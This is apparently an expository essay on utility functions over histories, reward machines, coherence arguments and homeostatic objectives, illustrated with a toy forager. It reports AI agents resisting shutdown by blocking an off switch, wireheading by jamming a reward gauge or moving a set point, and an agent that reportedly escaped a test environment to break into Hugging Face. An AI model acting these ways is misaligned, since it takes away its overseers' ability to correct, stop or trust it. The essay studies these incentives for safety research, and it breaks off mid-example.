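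Needs can run on different time scales without having different discount factors. A body may lose water in hours and fat in weeks, and the transition rules for its internal state already describe this. Keramati and Gutkin's theory uses one discount factor for all needs, so Pitis's theorem is no reason to add memory to it. The four-network agent of Dulberg and colleagues also used the same factor for each need. If a designer gave the water network a shorter horizon than the fat network and still added up their values with fixed weights, the agent might procrastinate.

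Counting the numbers an agent remembers gives only a rough measure of its memory, because a single number can hold an entire history. If a meal counts as 1, a rest counts as 0, and the discount factor is 1/10, the history "meal, rest, meal, meal" has a discounted sum of 1.011, whose digits record the whole sequence. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* uses this kind of coding to prove that a suitable function of one discounted sum can reproduce any utility function over histories. Pitis's numbers are more useful because the agent updates each with one multiplication and uses it directly as a weight.

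### Reward machines

When a reward depends on a few past events, a designer can represent the memory of those events explicitly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, do this with a finite-state machine. Events in the environment change the machine's state, which determines which rewards the agent can currently earn.

One example is a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. A reward machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to a "has coffee" state when the robot reaches the coffee. Reaching the office in the "has coffee" state gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with a reward of 0. The same step into the office gives 1 or 0 depending on whether the robot already has the coffee, so the reward is Markov on the robot's position and the machine's state together, but not on the position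 alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes such a machine as supplying just enough memory to make the reward Markov again.

The forager's energy can serve as a reward machine. The machine's states are the seven energy levels, meals and rests move it between them, and after each step it outputs a reward of minus the current level's distance from 3. An onlooker who knew the starting level and saw only meals and rests could compute every reward.

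Writing the memory down also speeds up learning. When the robot crosses a corridor without coffee, it can use the machine to look up the reward it would have received if it had been carrying coffee, and learn from both cases. An agent that cannot inspect its reward function would have to cross the corridor again with coffee to learn that reward.

A machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can express rewards that depend on which of a finite number of regular expressions (patterns that a device with finite memory can recognise) match the history. A machine with finitely many states cannot count without limit. If a forager wants to take exactly as many nuts from a store as it put in, and the store holds at most 50 nuts, a machine with about 50 states is enough, but no finite machine works for stores of every size.

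Finite reward machines also cannot express some preferences about the infinite future. Suppose a forager eats with probability ε at every step. It is certain to eat infinitely many meals if ε is above 0, but never eats if ε is 0. If it cares only about eating forever, the utility of its policy jumps at ε = 0. A discounted sum of rewards from a reward machine cannot represent this jump because it changes continuously with the policy. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "it will always eat again", can express the preference. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) therefore ranks reward machines below temporal logic.

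That ranking holds for goals that a history either meets or fails to meet. Temporal logic gives every history a 1 or a 0, so it can't rank three histories as good, better and best, which a reward machine can do. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compared 17 ways of specifying goals by the rankings of policies they allow, and found that neither temporal logic nor reward machines could express everything the other could.

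Recent extensions give the machines more memory. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds variables, so that one specification can handle counts of any size. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) criticises an earlier design by Zhou and Li that lets rewards be any function of the whole history, because suitable functions would make the machine unnecessary.

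Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack to reward machines. A stack is a pile of symbols from which the machine can read and remove only the top one. In their example, an agent has to find treasure in a maze and return by the same route. It puts each move on the stack on the way in, then takes the moves off one by one and makes the opposite of each to get back. No ordinary reward machine can do this for routes of every length.

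The memory an agent needs depends on how much of the stack it uses. With four directions, there are 1,398,101 possible stacks of up to ten moves, and an agent with a separate entry for each would need a table that many times larger. In the maze, however, the agent can choose its next move from the top symbol alone, which has only five possible values, counting an empty stack. According to Varricchione and colleagues, an agent can ignore the rest of the stack without loss if all states that share the top few symbols have the same value and the same best actions. The machine still has to store the whole route to give the right rewards, so computing the rewards for a history can take far more memory than choosing good actions.

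## Whether a utility over histories rules anything out

No ranking of meals and rests fits the hungry forager's choices, but a utility function fits them once its domain includes energy. Enlarging the domain also made utility functions fit a taste for variety, a guest who won't take the best chair, and people who care about what might have happened. If a theorist may always enlarge the domain, perhaps every behaviour fits some utility function. If so, knowing that an agent has a utility function over histories would not help us predict what it will do.

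### A utility function for every policy

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah shows that any policy that picks a single action after each history maximises some utility function over histories. The function gives utility 1 to the action that the policy would take after a given history, and 0 to any other action. Over ten steps, an agent that follows the policy scores 10, and each departure loses a point that the agent can't win back later.

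Shah was answering the argument that a very capable AI system would avoid choices that are sure to lose it something it values, so it would look to us like an expected-utility maximiser, and that such maximisers are dangerous. Shah replies that the danger comes from systems that pursue goals. Under this construction, a robot that just twitches also maximises expected utility, and so does an agent that always picks the option labelled "A".

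A co-author of an earlier paper with the same idea pointed out a gap in Shah's version. Suppose energy 0 kills the forager, its policy is always to rest, and it is at energy 1. If it rests, it scores 1 and dies. If it eats, it loses that point but reaches energy 3, where it can rest three times for a total of 3. Eating therefore has higher utility, even though the utility function was supposed to fit a policy of always resting. Giving 0 at every step after the agent first departs from its policy fixes this, because eating now leads to a total of 0. Both versions work under Shah's assumption that nothing can end the agent's life early.

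After a single departure from the policy, the corrected utility function assigns 0 to every plan, so it no longer favours what the policy would do from there. We can avoid this by giving each step a third of the weight of the step before. If a step has weight 1, departing at that step loses 1, while complying at every later step gains at most 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1/2.

A utility over histories is harder to fit to a policy that relies on chance. Suppose the forager tosses a fair coin at each of ten steps, so that all 1,024 histories are equally likely. The policy's expected utility is the average over those histories, so unless they all have the same utility, the forager would do better by always taking the steps that lead to the best one. The policy is therefore optimal only for an agent that is indifferent between all the histories.

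### How many policies each domain allows

A forager that starts at energy 3 and lives for ten steps has one possible history before its first action, and the number doubles each step to reach 512 before its tenth. It therefore has 1,023 decision points with two possible actions at each, which gives 2^1023 deterministic policies. Shah's construction can fit a utility over histories to every one of these policies, while utilities over narrower domains fit far fewer.

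| What the action may depend on | Choices to specify | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 1,023 | 2^1023, about 9 × 10^307 |
| Energy and the step number | 50 | 2^50, about 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Energy alone | 7 | 2^7 = 128 |
| Energy alone, always moving as close to 3 as possible | 0 | 1 |

(The second row has 50 choices instead of 70 because the forager can't reach every energy level in its early steps.)

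A single life can refute the model that a forager follows a fixed rule based on its energy. If the forager starts at energy 1 and then eats, rests, eats, rests and eats, it reaches energy 3 twice. It rests the first time and eats the second, so it can't be following a fixed rule. Of the 1,024 possible ten-step lives that start at energy 3, only 12 fit any of the 128 rules, so any of the other 1,012 would refute the model.

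If the rule may also depend on the step number, it can fit any single life by listing the ten actions in order, so refuting it takes two lives. Suppose the forager eats and then rests in one life, and rests and then eats in the other. Both lives reach energy 4 with eight steps left. If the forager then eats in one and rests in the other, it is not following any rule based only on energy and the step number.

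The unrestricted model is consistent with this too, since the two lives are different histories and may call for different actions. To refute it, an observer would need to see the forager act differently after the same complete history, which a single forager never has twice. An experimenter could start two identical foragers in identical conditions and see them act differently. But a defender of the model could still say that the foragers were indifferent, or that the recorded histories had left something out.

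Leaving actions out of the domain makes the model easier to refute. Take a forager that looks one step ahead, is never indifferent, and cares only about the energy level it reaches. If it eats at 0, 3 and 6, it prefers reaching 2 to 0, 5 to 2, and 6 to 5. If it rests at 1 and 4, it prefers reaching 0 to 3, and 3 to 6. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function on energy levels fits all five choices. The five opposite choices also produce a cycle. What the forager does at 2 and 5 doesn't affect either cycle, so this model rules out 8 of the 128 rules. A utility function on pairs of energy and action would fit all 128.

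Shah agrees that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is more informative when its outcomes are momentary states of the world. But a utility function over such states leaves out much of what people care about, and Shah sees no reason to assume in advance that an AI system would have one.

### Which differences between outcomes may count

Philosophers had discussed this problem well before Shah's post. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because staying home would be cowardly.

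Maurice's preferences among Rome, the mountains and staying at home seem to run in a circle. He can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and the circle disappears. But if anyone may distinguish outcomes this way whenever their preferences look circular, transitivity rules out no preferences.

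Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home if cowardice is a good reason to prefer one to the other, but not merely because one of the offers came on a Tuesday. This lets the axioms rule out some preferences again, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. A follower of David Hume who thinks that reason cannot criticise basic preferences cannot make that judgement.

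For an animal, a biologist could use effects on survival, instead of reasonableness, to decide which differences are relevant. The forager's energy would then count as a relevant difference between two meals, but the time step at which it ate usually would not.

In *Rational Preference: Decision Theory as a Theory of Practical Rationality* (1996), James Dreier worries that the axioms become trivial without such a restriction. Fine individuation would then treat every difference as a different outcome. Maurice can never choose between his two ways of staying at home, because each requires him to have turned down something different. Dreier calls a preference between two such options impractical, since no behaviour could reveal it. Haskell's theory needs similar comparisons, in which an agent ranks the same plan after two different pasts.

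The difficulty extends to ordinary choices. Suppose someone chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. These choices seem intransitive, but Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y are available at different times and may differ in other ways that matter to the person. Behaviour alone therefore can't prove that the preferences are intransitive. According to Shah's rough summary, Dreier's solution is to ask people whether they were distinguishing the outcomes. If they weren't, their preferences are inconsistent.

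A forager cannot answer that question, but an experimenter can change the variable that might explain its choices. When Schuck-Paim and colleagues equalised their starlings' food intake, they no longer detected a shift in preference.

Dreier also thinks "maximise expected utility" is misleading as advice, because you are already doing so if your preferences satisfy the axioms, and you have no utility function to maximise if they don't. The useful advice is to attend to the axioms, which is hard until someone has settled what the outcomes are.

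### When a utility function is the shorter description

Many replies to Shah accept the construction and add a condition to the definition of "expected-utility maximiser". Issawiki's *Coherence and goal-directed agency discussion* lists several, such as that the agent's reward function must be simple or typical, or that the agent can turn extra resources into more utility.

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) calls a system's behaviour goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model the system as maximising expected utility. A chess program is usually easier to predict by asking how you would try to win than by working through its code. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts just as well as a much longer one that models the whole world and then looks up a utility function made from the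 robot's actual twitches.

That utility function also can't predict anything, because nobody can write it down until they know what the robot will do. Fernandez compares it to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

We can measure the length of a description of the forager's behavior in bits, where each bit answers one yes-or-no question. Specifying an arbitrary policy over ten steps takes 1,023 bits, and specifying a fixed rule on energy takes 7. If we already know that the forager moves as close as possible to a set point, specifying which of the seven levels is the set point takes about 2.8 bits.

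Shah objected that if Fernandez's definition could be used to show that AI is dangerous, it would show the same of laptops. For many people, the best available model of a laptop is that it wants something, yet they need not fear that it will take over the world. One reply under the post was that the definition should also cover harmless agents such as mice, and that danger grows with the power of the optimiser the best model describes. Another reader pointed out that to check whether a proposed AI system fits the definition, we would have to work out how the system behaves, and by then we could judge directly whether it is dangerous.

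Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, also accepts that the bare claim that an agent maximises expected utility is vacuous. She reads the original argument as the conditional claim that if an agent pursues goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. On this view, researchers should look for stronger assumptions than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

One such assumption is simplicity, which Kosoy used in later work on inferring an agent's utility function. A candidate function scores higher if a random policy would rarely do as well by it as the agent does, and scores lower the longer its description is.

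Suppose the forager starts at energy 3 and repeats "rest, eat, rest" for ten steps. A policy chosen by coin tosses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the same life, so a utility function that rewards exactly this life gets 10 bits of credit. Specifying the life also takes 10 bits, so the function gains nothing overall. A utility function equal to minus the total distance of the forager's energy from 3 also has this life as its unique optimum. Its formula may take more than 10 bits to write down, but the length stays the same however long the forager lives. After 100 steps, both functions get 100 bits of credit, but the first now takes 100 bits to specify.

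### Pressure on preferences inside the agent

A utility function can fit an agent's behaviour even when the preferences that produced that behaviour conflict. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that such an agent still has a reason to change. Shah's construction shows only that every behaviour is possible, and behaviour that is compatible with coherent preferences may still become less likely as the agent changes.

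One example is a bot that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. The bot may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it has separate internal preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own standards and could do better by making the weights consistent.

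Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying the stop. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are stationary, but we would expect the second to drive off once its occupants settle their disagreement.

The forager's circular rule can therefore make it exploitable, but its behaviour alone does not show whether it does. If the forager eats at 0, 3 and 6 and rests at 1 and 4 because it has a fixed response at each level, it has no internal conflict. But if its brain ranks the energy levels it can reach, those rankings form a circle, and an experimenter who could trade energy levels with it could exploit them.

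Grace expects an agent that resolves such conflicts to end up with preferences close to its original ones. If it was willing to give anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more likely settle on twelve than start wanting one particular sequence of trades. It will also waste less by undoing its own work, as a company does when each new chief executive reverses the last one's plans. For both reasons, becoming more coherent should usually make an agent look more goal-directed.

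It is unclear how strong this pressure is. Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists conditions under which the pressure would lead an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the conflict and alter its preferences, and the likely losses must be large enough to matter. It must also respond to a loss by reforming, instead of accepting the loss because each trade that led to it was acceptable. Grace notes that people have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and many still make Allais's choices.

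An agent with odd but consistent preferences, such as valuing a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days, has no internal conflict to resolve. But its owner may still want to change it. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have had the same ball for $2 less.

### Selection by graded outcomes

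Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing on coherence was one of Shah's targets, replied under Shah's post that the objection misses how the argument works in practice. Suppose an agent will pay a penny for each swap in a circle of apples, bananas and cherries. Trading in circles will score badly in almost any training environment that grades later outcomes. Training will therefore remove both the behaviour and any preference for histories full of circular trades. Yudkowsky thinks natural selection has done the same to animals.

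Yudkowsky's comment cites the break-in at Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, as an example of AI systems acting coherently enough to succeed. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported on 22 July that an agent powered by OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the site while pursuing a high score on a benchmark. The comment and its replies therefore date from July 2026 or later.

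Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered that the argument has two parts. The first is to show that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is to argue from there that a highly competent agent will behave in the ways people worry about. Without the first part, the agent might want to act randomly and never plan ahead, and it could satisfy that desire perfectly. Byrnes accepts that training on graded outcomes is a good reason to believe the first part. He too expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but he stresses that no theorem guarantees this and that it is a prediction about how people will build them.

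He illustrates the gap with a pretend stock market in a school. If the pupils care about making the prices show funny numbers, and not about ending up with the most play money, they will pass up many easy profits. Another participant replied that those pupils would soon run out of money, and that traders with coherent strategies would then dominate the market. This is again an argument about selection, and it depends on some of the traders wanting to make money.

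Suppose a trainer starts foragers at energy 3, grades them by their total distance from 3 over ten steps, and keeps only those with the best possible score. Only one of the 1,024 lives achieves that score, so the trainer can predict everything the surviving foragers will do in that test. But that life passes through only 10 of the 1,023 decision points. Because the actions at the other 1,013 don't affect the grade, 2^1013 policies get the top score, including many that would behave absurdly after one unexpected meal.

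Starting some foragers at each of the seven energy levels helps a little, and the trainer then grades 70 of the 7,161 decisions. Whether the surviving foragers also behave sensibly in the ungraded decisions depends on how they learn. A learner that can store only a rule for each energy level cannot store an arbitrary list of responses to histories, so if it behaves well in training, it is likely to behave well elsewhere. Selection must therefore be combined with something like the simplicity that Fernandez and Kosoy emphasise.

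The theorem can also rule out some behaviour when resources are limited. In a separate online discussion with Shah, another participant argued that even a bacterium searching for food has to use its resources efficiently, so treating it as an expected-utility maximiser yields predictions that could be wrong. Shah agreed, provided that the observer first assumes what counts as a resource and that the bacterium cares how it uses resources only because of what they achieve. For the forager, this means assuming that coins matter only for what they buy. We could then say that someone who pays to swap fruit back and forth has lost out.

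### Keeping options open

Even if we know only the domain of an agent's utility function, we can sometimes predict something about its behaviour. In *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* (2021), Alex Turner found that most utility functions over states lead an agent to keep its options open, but that this tendency disappears for utility functions over action-observation histories, which record everything the agent does and sees.

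A small version of the forager shows why. Suppose that it collapses at energy 0, and its energy then stays at 0 whether it tries to eat or rest. It is now at energy 1 with three steps left. Resting makes it collapse, while eating takes it to energy 3, from which it can end at 1, 4 or 6. We draw a utility for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, and the forager aims for the outcome with the highest utility.

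| Utility defined on | Outcomes open after eating | Outcomes open after resting | Chance that eating is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final energy | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Sequence of energy levels | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Actions and energy levels | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

In the last row, a collapsed forager still has four possible sequences of attempted meals and rests, each equally likely to have the highest utility, so collapsing leaves as many outcomes open as staying healthy. This result depends on whether actions count in themselves. A sequence of energy levels is also a history, and for utilities over those sequences the forager avoids collapse even more often than for utilities over final energy.

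These fractions describe randomly drawn utilities, and neither evolution nor an AI designer draws utilities at random. In a comment on Shah's post, Turner acknowledged this limit on his related results for states, but thought one could still learn a lot from them about the pressures on an optimising agent. He also agreed that some reward functions on states make twitching or doing nothing the best policy, though most of the utilities he considered do not.

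A utility function over actions and energy levels can give the forager a strong reason to stay healthy. If a history's utility is the negative of the total distance between its energy levels and 3, eating at energy 1 is best, because the total over the three steps is 2 instead of 9. The domain allows this preference but doesn't make it likely. Some AI researchers hope to use that freedom to design systems that don't resist being switched off.

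## Specifying objectives when internal state matters

The designer of a forager that collects berries has to decide only what counts as a berry and how much each one is worth. If the forager's own energy also matters, the designer has more decisions to make, and each changes what the forager does.

### What a designer has to decide

The designer has to choose which internal variables the objective includes. Suppose the forager has both a hydration level and an energy level, each with a set point of 3. Drinking raises hydration by 2 and lowers energy by 1, eating raises energy by 2 and lowers hydration by 1, and resting lowers both by 1. If the objective includes only energy, the forager rests, eats and rests as before and never drinks. After those three steps, its hydration has fallen from 3 to 0.

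The set point determines how much the forager eats. The table shows the best long-run behaviour of the earlier forager, whose only internal variable is energy.

| Set point | Energy levels it visits | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 4, 3, 2 | one every three steps |
| 5 | 6, 5 | one every two steps |
| 6 | 6 | one every step |

Moving the set point from 3 to 5 increases the forager's food use by half, because energy can't rise above 6 and part of each meal goes to waste.

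When an agent has more than one need, the designer also has to decide how to trade them off. At energy 2 and hydration 1, a drink leaves the forager 2 units from its energy set point and exactly at its hydration set point. A meal leaves it 1 unit from its energy set point and 3 from its hydration set point. If both needs have the same weight, the forager drinks. If hydration has less than a third of energy's weight, it eats and its hydration drops to 0. A designer can create such weights by accident, since measuring energy from 0 to 60 instead of 0 to 6 makes every energy deviation ten times as large.

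An open-ended goal, such as collecting gold, can outweigh a bodily need. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, suggests penalties that grow much faster than the deviation from a set point, so that gold can't outweigh a serious need. This works only if the penalty can grow large enough. The forager's energy is never more than 3 units from its set point, so a squared penalty never exceeds 9, and ten berries worth 1 each would outweigh it. Pihlakas also discusses a strict priority rule, under which the agent pursues gold only after its needs reach a threshold.

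Asking a person to value every combination of needs takes too long, so designers usually pick a formula and a few numbers to use in it. They must also decide whether the agent may change its internal variables or set points directly, which is possible for a robot that can edit its own software.

### Altering the gauge or the set point

Suppose the forager senses its energy through a gauge. It can use a step to jam the gauge, which then reads 3 from that point on, or to move its own set point. Either action uses 1 unit of energy, as resting does. The forager starts at energy 3 and plans six steps ahead.

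| Plan | Total distance by the agent's own measure | Total distance of actual energy from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Eat and rest as usual | 4 | 4 |
| Jam the gauge, then rest | 0 | 15 |
| Move the set point to 0, then rest | 3 | 15 |

A forager that values its gauge reading will jam the gauge, and one that values being close to its set point, whatever that is, will move the set point. Both then starve. Rewarding the fall in drive, as Keramati and Gutkin's theory does, doesn't help, because moving the set point can earn more than eating. At energy 0, a meal reduces the distance to the set point from 3 to 1, for a reward of 2, while moving the set point to 0 reduces the distance to 0, for a reward of 3.

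AI researchers call this kind of shortcut wireheading, a reference to experiments that rewarded rats with electrical brain stimulation. Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue that wireheading makes reinforcement learning unsuitable for very capable agents, because such agents have an incentive to bypass the sensor that supplies their reward.

Some changes of set point are useful, so a designer shouldn't forbid them all. An animal that fattens up for winter, for example, needs a higher set point in autumn. The designer could fix a rule in advance that the forager can't change, such as 3 in summer and 5 in winter. But if the rule depends on a calendar that the forager can alter, the calendar becomes another gauge it can tamper with.

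### Utility functions on a model of the world

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent's utility should depend on its model of the world instead of its raw observations. The agent first uses its history of observations and actions to infer a model of its environment, including parts it can't observe directly. It then calculates utility from the states in that model.

The forager does this by estimating its actual energy and applying the utility function to the estimate. It predicts that if it jams the gauge and rests, the gauge will read 3 while the forager's energy falls to 0. That plan scores −15, against −4 for eating and resting as usual, so the forager leaves the gauge alone. It also has a reason to keep the gauge working, because it makes worse choices when it doesn't know its energy.

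The same reasoning applies to the set point if the forager evaluates the future with its present utility function. Moving the set point from its present value of 3 to 0 leads to a total distance of 15, measured from 3. Hibbard argued more generally that, under the usual assumptions, an agent would decline a chance to rewrite its utility function.

This reply requires the forager to have a model of itself. It has to represent the gauge as a device whose readings normally depend on energy, and know that its own actions can break that link. If its model treats the reading and the energy as the same thing, jamming the gauge when energy is 0 looks as good as eating. The forager also has to predict how it would behave with a different set point.

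The forager learns its model from experience, so the designer can't know in advance which part of the model will represent energy. The utility function therefore has to include a description that identifies that part. Hibbard accepted that such descriptions build in assumptions about the environment and won't work in every possible environment.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard answers the worry that the model may be wrong by arguing that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler failures than wireheading, such as picking up a pistol to dry its hair. That is true of many errors, but an error about the gauge is harder to notice, because a forager that confuses its gauge with its energy will keep getting high readings until it starves.

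Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent's actions instead. Their agent treats rewards as evidence about what its utility function should be, which would normally give it a reason to manipulate that evidence. They therefore allow an action only if the rewards the agent expects to see match the rewards implied by its beliefs about the utility function. A jammed gauge would break this match. The designer doesn't have to list the forbidden actions, but the agent's beliefs have to be good enough to reveal the mismatch.

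### Set points and objectives that always want more

A forager that gets a point for every berry it collects can always benefit from another bush. One that wants to keep its energy near 3 needs only one meal every three steps, so a second bush has no value to it as long as the first is reliable. Pihlakas expects bounded objectives like this to make agents less greedy and to weaken the incentive for extreme actions.

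But a set point limits only how much energy the forager wants, not how much it will do to stay at that level. If the bush might fail next year, the forager gains from storing food, guarding the bush and driving rivals away. Raising the chance of a meal from 99% to 99.9% still has some value, and so does raising it further. Each precaution is worth less than the last, so a penalty on effort would eventually stop the forager, but the designer has to include one.

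An objective with diminishing returns lies between the two. Each extra unit of gold is worth less than the one before, so the agent always wants more gold but comes to prefer silver if it has little silver. Pihlakas recommends set points for bodily needs and diminishing returns for open-ended goals such as money.

### Testing agents on set points

Pihlakas built several small grid worlds to test whether agents can pursue objectives that depend on their internal state. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 area for 400 steps. In the simplest task, it collects as much food as possible. In others, it loses points when its food or water level is too low or too high, and one task adds gold that it can collect without limit.

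The reinforcement learning agents trained for about a million steps with three standard algorithms. Pihlakas compared them with the language model GPT-4o mini, random moves and handwritten rules. The table gives average scores on layouts the agents had not trained on.

| Task | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
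| Food within limits | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and water within limits | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and water within limits, plus gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |

The trained agents collected unlimited food almost perfectly, but with limits they did about as badly as moving at random. Practising and testing on the same layout raised the best score for food within limits only to −72.91. The handwritten rules show that the tasks are possible. GPT-4o mini had only one run per task, so its scores are less reliable.

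The agents of Dulberg and colleagues learned to regulate four needs at once, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning can't handle set points. Feedback may be one reason for the difference, since Dulberg's agents got a reward for every move towards a set point, whereas Pihlakas's agents got penalties for being outside the limits. A penalty indicates that something is wrong but gives less guidance about which step would improve it.

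In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and tested two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. At each of 100 steps, a model read the current internal levels, the full history and a separate score for each objective, and replied with how much to consume. Each level had a target of 100. The model earned 1 point for every unit consumed, and when a level was more than 10 units from its target, it lost 10 points for each unit of deviation. Random changes lowered each level by about 1 unit per step on average, so a model could gain only about 10 extra points over a run by staying near the top of the unpenalized range.

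Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to regulate, but when they had two independent levels, they sometimes drove one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for 41 steps and then began to overconsume, finishing 227 units above the target. In another, it finished 10,978 units above. At step 99 of that run, it gained 325 points for consuming 325 units and lost 109,840 points for the deviation.

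In another task, models divided ten units per step between two stocks, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. Claude 3.5 Haiku started one run with fairly even splits but gave everything to one stock from step 11 onwards. By the published formula, it earned about 254 points from harvesting, compared with the 337 it would have earned with an even final balance. The imbalance penalty at the last step alone was 460. Telling the models to balance the stocks helped but did not prevent all the failures.

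Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations but don't test them. Training may have encouraged the models to add up rewards in a way that favours extremes, though adding up the scores the models were shown would have favoured stopping. The models may also have copied their own recent actions. This fits the most extreme run better, since consumption rose through 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 on successive steps, as if the model were continuing a number pattern.

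Both were small models released in 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each model ten times on each task, but they present only selected runs and don't report how often each failure occurred.

### An agent whose drive includes another's need

An agent's utility can depend on another agent's internal state. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, simulated two agents, only one of which could reach food. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. The agent with food could eat it or pass it to its partner. The episode ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps.

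Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with food. The first version's objective depended only on its own drive. The second had the same objective but could also see its partner's energy. The third couldn't see its partner's energy, but half its partner's drive was added to its own. The fourth had the added drive and could see its partner's energy.

Only the two versions with the added drive learned to share reliably. The one that couldn't see its partner's energy passed food often, whether or not its partner needed it. The one that could see it passed food mainly when its partner's energy was low. The same pattern appeared in two larger worlds where agents moved around. Without the added drive, information about the partner's hunger made no difference, because the agent's objective didn't depend on it.

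The designer also has to choose the weight on the partner's drive, which is one half here. If two foragers are at energy 1 and one of them has a meal, giving it away leaves the owner at 0 and its partner at 3, for a combined drive of 3. Eating it leaves the owner at 3 and its partner at 0, for a combined drive of 1.5, so the owner eats. If the owner starts at 3 instead, eating gives a combined drive of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and sharing gives 1, so it shares.

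In a later version, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents infer their partner's energy from its emotional expressions. They learn to do this by matching their own expressions to their own internal states. This is more realistic, but it brings back the shortcut problem. If an agent's drive depends on how hungry its partner looks, it can reduce that drive by stopping its partner from looking hungry.

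### Preferences about more than the future state

Some designers want an agent to accept being switched off. Suppose a robot forager gets a point for each berry in the store tonight, and its keeper reaches for the off switch at noon. The robot will gather more berries if it blocks the switch, so it has a reason to do so if its utility depends only on tonight's store.

Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from all other preferences, such as those about what happens along the way. He suggests an AI system could have both kinds. The robot could want berries in the store and its keeper to stay in control throughout the day. The first preference makes it useful, and the second gives it a reason to leave the switch alone.

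The main objection is that someone has to specify what "in control" means, and a capable agent may find cases the designer did not foresee. For example, the robot might talk its keeper out of ever using the switch, and the designer may not have specified whether the keeper is still in control. The designer also has to weight the two preferences against each other. If the robot loses 10 points for taking control and gains one point per berry, it will take control to get 11 extra berries.

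This preference is about the history, but the robot doesn't have to remember the whole day. It only needs a flag that records whether it has ever overridden its keeper, as with the player who wants to win without cheating. One could then call it a preference for a future state in which the flag is clear, except that no later action can undo an override. But if the flag is a stored record that the robot can erase, the designer has created another gauge it can tamper with.

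Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of a dog that has picked up something unpleasant. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers obeying to disobeying. Similarly, an agent might not mind interfering with a shutdown switch when nobody has asked it to stop, but prefer to comply once someone has. Thorstad uses this to criticise a theorem of Elliott Thornley's, which suggests that capable agents will usually try to influence their own shutdown. The theorem assumes that an agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the switch. An agent that cares about people's wishes would probably violate that assumption once someone had made a request, though Thornley doubts that training will reliably produce such an agent.

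### Preferences only between histories of the same length

In 2025 Thornley proposed an approach meant to work even if an agent has the wrong goals. The agent should have preferences between histories that last equally long before shutdown, but none between histories of different lengths. For example, it may prefer five berries to four in a two-step history, but it has no preference between a one-step history and a two-step history, however many berries each contains.

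Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent sometimes chooses one history and sometimes the other. Its preferences are incomplete, like those of Wentworth's committee, so adding a berry to the longer history doesn't create a preference for it. They resemble a separate utility function for each history length, with no common unit or zero point. The lack of a common scale was a defect for the hungry forager, but Thornley finds it useful because it keeps the agent from giving up berries to live longer.

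Suppose the keeper plans to switch the robot off after one step. If the robot blocks the switch, it loses one berry but makes a second step much more likely.

| Action | Berries if it runs for one step | Berries if it runs for two steps | Chance of a second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 2 | 5 | 10% |
| Block the switch | 1 | 4 | 90% |

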